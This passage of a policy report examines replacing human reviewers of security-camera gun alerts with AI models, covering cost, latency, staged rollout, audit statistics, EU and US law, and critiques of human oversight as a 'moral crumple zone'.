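A model review costs less than a human one, which cost 32 cents in the earlier staffing example. Junca and Junca paid between 0.4 and 0.9 cents a clip, and Yagersew paid about 0.6 cents. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a higher cost, about 11 cents per network-security alert, because the software looked up further evidence several times. If software closed nine in ten alerts in the staffing example, two seats could do the work of eight.

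Operators can reduce the cost further by filtering the video first. *DAT* (2026) describes a small model at the camera that sent only 13.71 percent of cases to a large model.

Speed is a bigger problem for gun detection. Gemini took a median of 21 seconds to classify a clip from the home, and more than 74 seconds for the slowest tenth. At times the service took minutes or returned no result. Wu and colleagues' model took less than half a second because it output a rule instead of written reasoning. A desk that promises to respond within seconds needs a model as fast as that, and should send the alert to a person whenever the software is late.

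### A safe order for removing people

A company can hand over the work in stages, starting with the mistakes that are easiest to undo:

1. Run the software silently. It records a verdict on every alert, but reviewers don't see the verdict and handle the alert as usual.
2. Let it rank the queue, while people still judge every alert.
3. Let it close only the alerts that it is surest are false, such as an umbrella in good light.
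4. Have people check a random sample of the closed alerts, and keep the footage long enough to reopen them.
5. Keep a person in charge of actions that nobody can undo, such as sending armed police or locking down a school.

Hiding the software's verdicts from reviewers in the first stage prevents automation bias from making the software look better than it is. When the software and the reviewer disagree, a second person should decide which verdict is right without knowing who gave which. A few days may be enough to learn how many false alerts the software would remove. Learning whether it would also close real alerts takes much longer, unless the company adds staged events.

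Sandireddy's method shows how to use staged events to set the threshold for closing alerts. The company scores n real or staged guns, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and closes only alerts that score below the one in position k:

k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

α is the share of alerts for real guns that the company is willing to close by mistake. For a limit of 1 percent, it needs at least 99 guns. With exactly 99, k is 1, so the software can close only alerts that score lower than all of them. With fewer, k is zero and the software cannot close any alerts.

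The limit holds on average, and only if future guns resemble those in the test. It also applies to all guns together, not to each type. When Sandireddy set a limit of 5 percent for missed fires and smoke, the detectors still missed more than 8 percent of the images that showed only smoke. A company that tested mostly rifles could close too many alerts about pistols.

The company should return to the first stage whenever the model, its instructions or the camera's position changes. It should also keep a person making the decisions that may end up in court. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026) quotes a detective who said, "AI can't testify in court; we still have to make the final call".

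### What a clean audit proves

Suppose people check a random sample of 3,000 closed alerts and find no real events. By the rule from the section on measuring accuracy, the share of real events among all closed alerts is then probably below:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 percent

The confidence level is 95 percent. One real event in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent. At 15 seconds per alert, the audit would take 12.5 hours.

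A limit of 0.1 percent is nearly useless for guns. The vendor in the staffing example receives 20,000 alerts a day. If software closes 90 percent of them, the limit would allow 18 real events a day among them, or about 6,600 a year. At one gun a year for every 1,000 cameras, the vendor's 10,000 cameras would record only ten a year. The software could close all ten and stay within the limit, and the chance that even one of them would turn up in the sample is less than one in 200.

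The audit measures what share of the closed alerts are real. A school needs to know how often the software closes a real alert, which can be measured only with a collection of real or staged events. If the software closes none of 300 alerts from staged guns, it probably closes fewer than 1 percent of alerts from similar guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a school district whose system identified six real firearms. Even if that system missed none, its record would show only that it catches at least 61 percent of real firearms.

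The random audit is still worth doing for common events, such as trespassing, and for mistakes nobody thought to stage. The 3,000 alerts should include a few planted guns to test whether the auditors would notice a real one.

Auditors can also focus on cases where they expect errors. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a check of 4,081 clips in which a camera-tampering detector had raised no alert. Simple rules screened all the clips, and people reviewed 69 of them and found two missed events. Both involved something held close to the lens, so the developers knew what to fix. Most of the 69 clips weren't chosen at random, so the two misses couldn't be used to estimate a miss rate.

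Some developers hand review to software without checking its decisions. In *INSIGHT* (2026), a system for mapping safety equipment inside buildings, a second model rejected 15,422 detections, including 136 of fire-alarm pull stations, and nobody checked which rejections were right.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, so a company could comply while letting software close some alerts without human review.

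The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate.

In an EU shop with a system like the one at Sainsbury's, two people would therefore have to confirm a match before staff asked a shopper to leave. This would help if the software had picked the wrong face, but not necessarily if staff approached the wrong shopper, as seems to have happened in East Dulwich.

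None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

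Annex III doesn't mention gun detection, but it covers software used to dispatch emergency services or decide which calls come first, which might include a program that sends police to a school. A gun detector recognises objects and doesn't identify people, so the two-person rule wouldn't apply to it.

### What US law requires

The Federal Trade Commission did not treat human review as a sufficient safeguard in its cases involving two companies. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition recklessly. The software sent matches to shop employees, who followed customers, searched them or called the police. In one incident, employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy, keep poor-quality pictures out of it, or properly train staff about false positives.

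Rite Aid agreed to an order that barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The order also required the company to have safeguards for any similar biometric system and to stop using one if it couldn't control the risks.

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well its school scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement bars misleading claims about accuracy, false alarms and labour savings, and it let some schools cancel their contracts, but it doesn't require human review. The order binds only Evolv, but the law against deceptive advertising also covers a vendor that claims its software verifies alerts as well as people do.

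States have mostly influenced gun detection in schools through funding. In 2024, legislatures in Missouri and Kansas passed bills that tied money to conditions such as a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology, before the governors used their vetoes. Such conditions affect which product a school can buy with the grant. No state seems to have a general rule that a person must confirm a gun alert before police respond. Local alarm rules, such as Seattle's, and the risk of lawsuits currently give vendors stronger reasons to keep reviewers than state law does.

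### Does a required reviewer only absorb blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argued in 2019 that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could barely control. She called this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer who has five seconds to judge a still picture fits the description, because the vendor chose the threshold, the picture and the time limit, even though the reviewer made the final decision.

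Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He reported in 2022 that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make a flawed system look safe and shift responsibility away from those who chose it. He proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

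Many reviewers do more than absorb blame. Queensland's vendor reviewers rejected about 95 percent of the cases the software flagged, and the revenue office then rejected 17 percent of the rest. Without these reviewers, the state could have wrongly fined millions of people. Removing a weak reviewer also doesn't better protect the person in front of the camera.

Elish and Green's criticism applies best to rules that require a person without saying what that person must achieve. It may also become more relevant as software improves. If a model closes the easy alerts and attaches a persuasive explanation to the rest, reviewers will have less practice at rejecting alerts and more reason to accept them. The rejection rate could fall from 95 percent to 5 percent, and that change alone would not show whether the software had improved or the reviewers had stopped checking.

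Regulators could test whether reviewers catch false alerts by requiring vendors to mix staged ones, with convincing explanations, into the reviewers' normal work and report how many are rejected. If most reviewers approve the staged alerts, the fault lies with the company that designed the job, and a court should be slow to blame the reviewer who was on duty.
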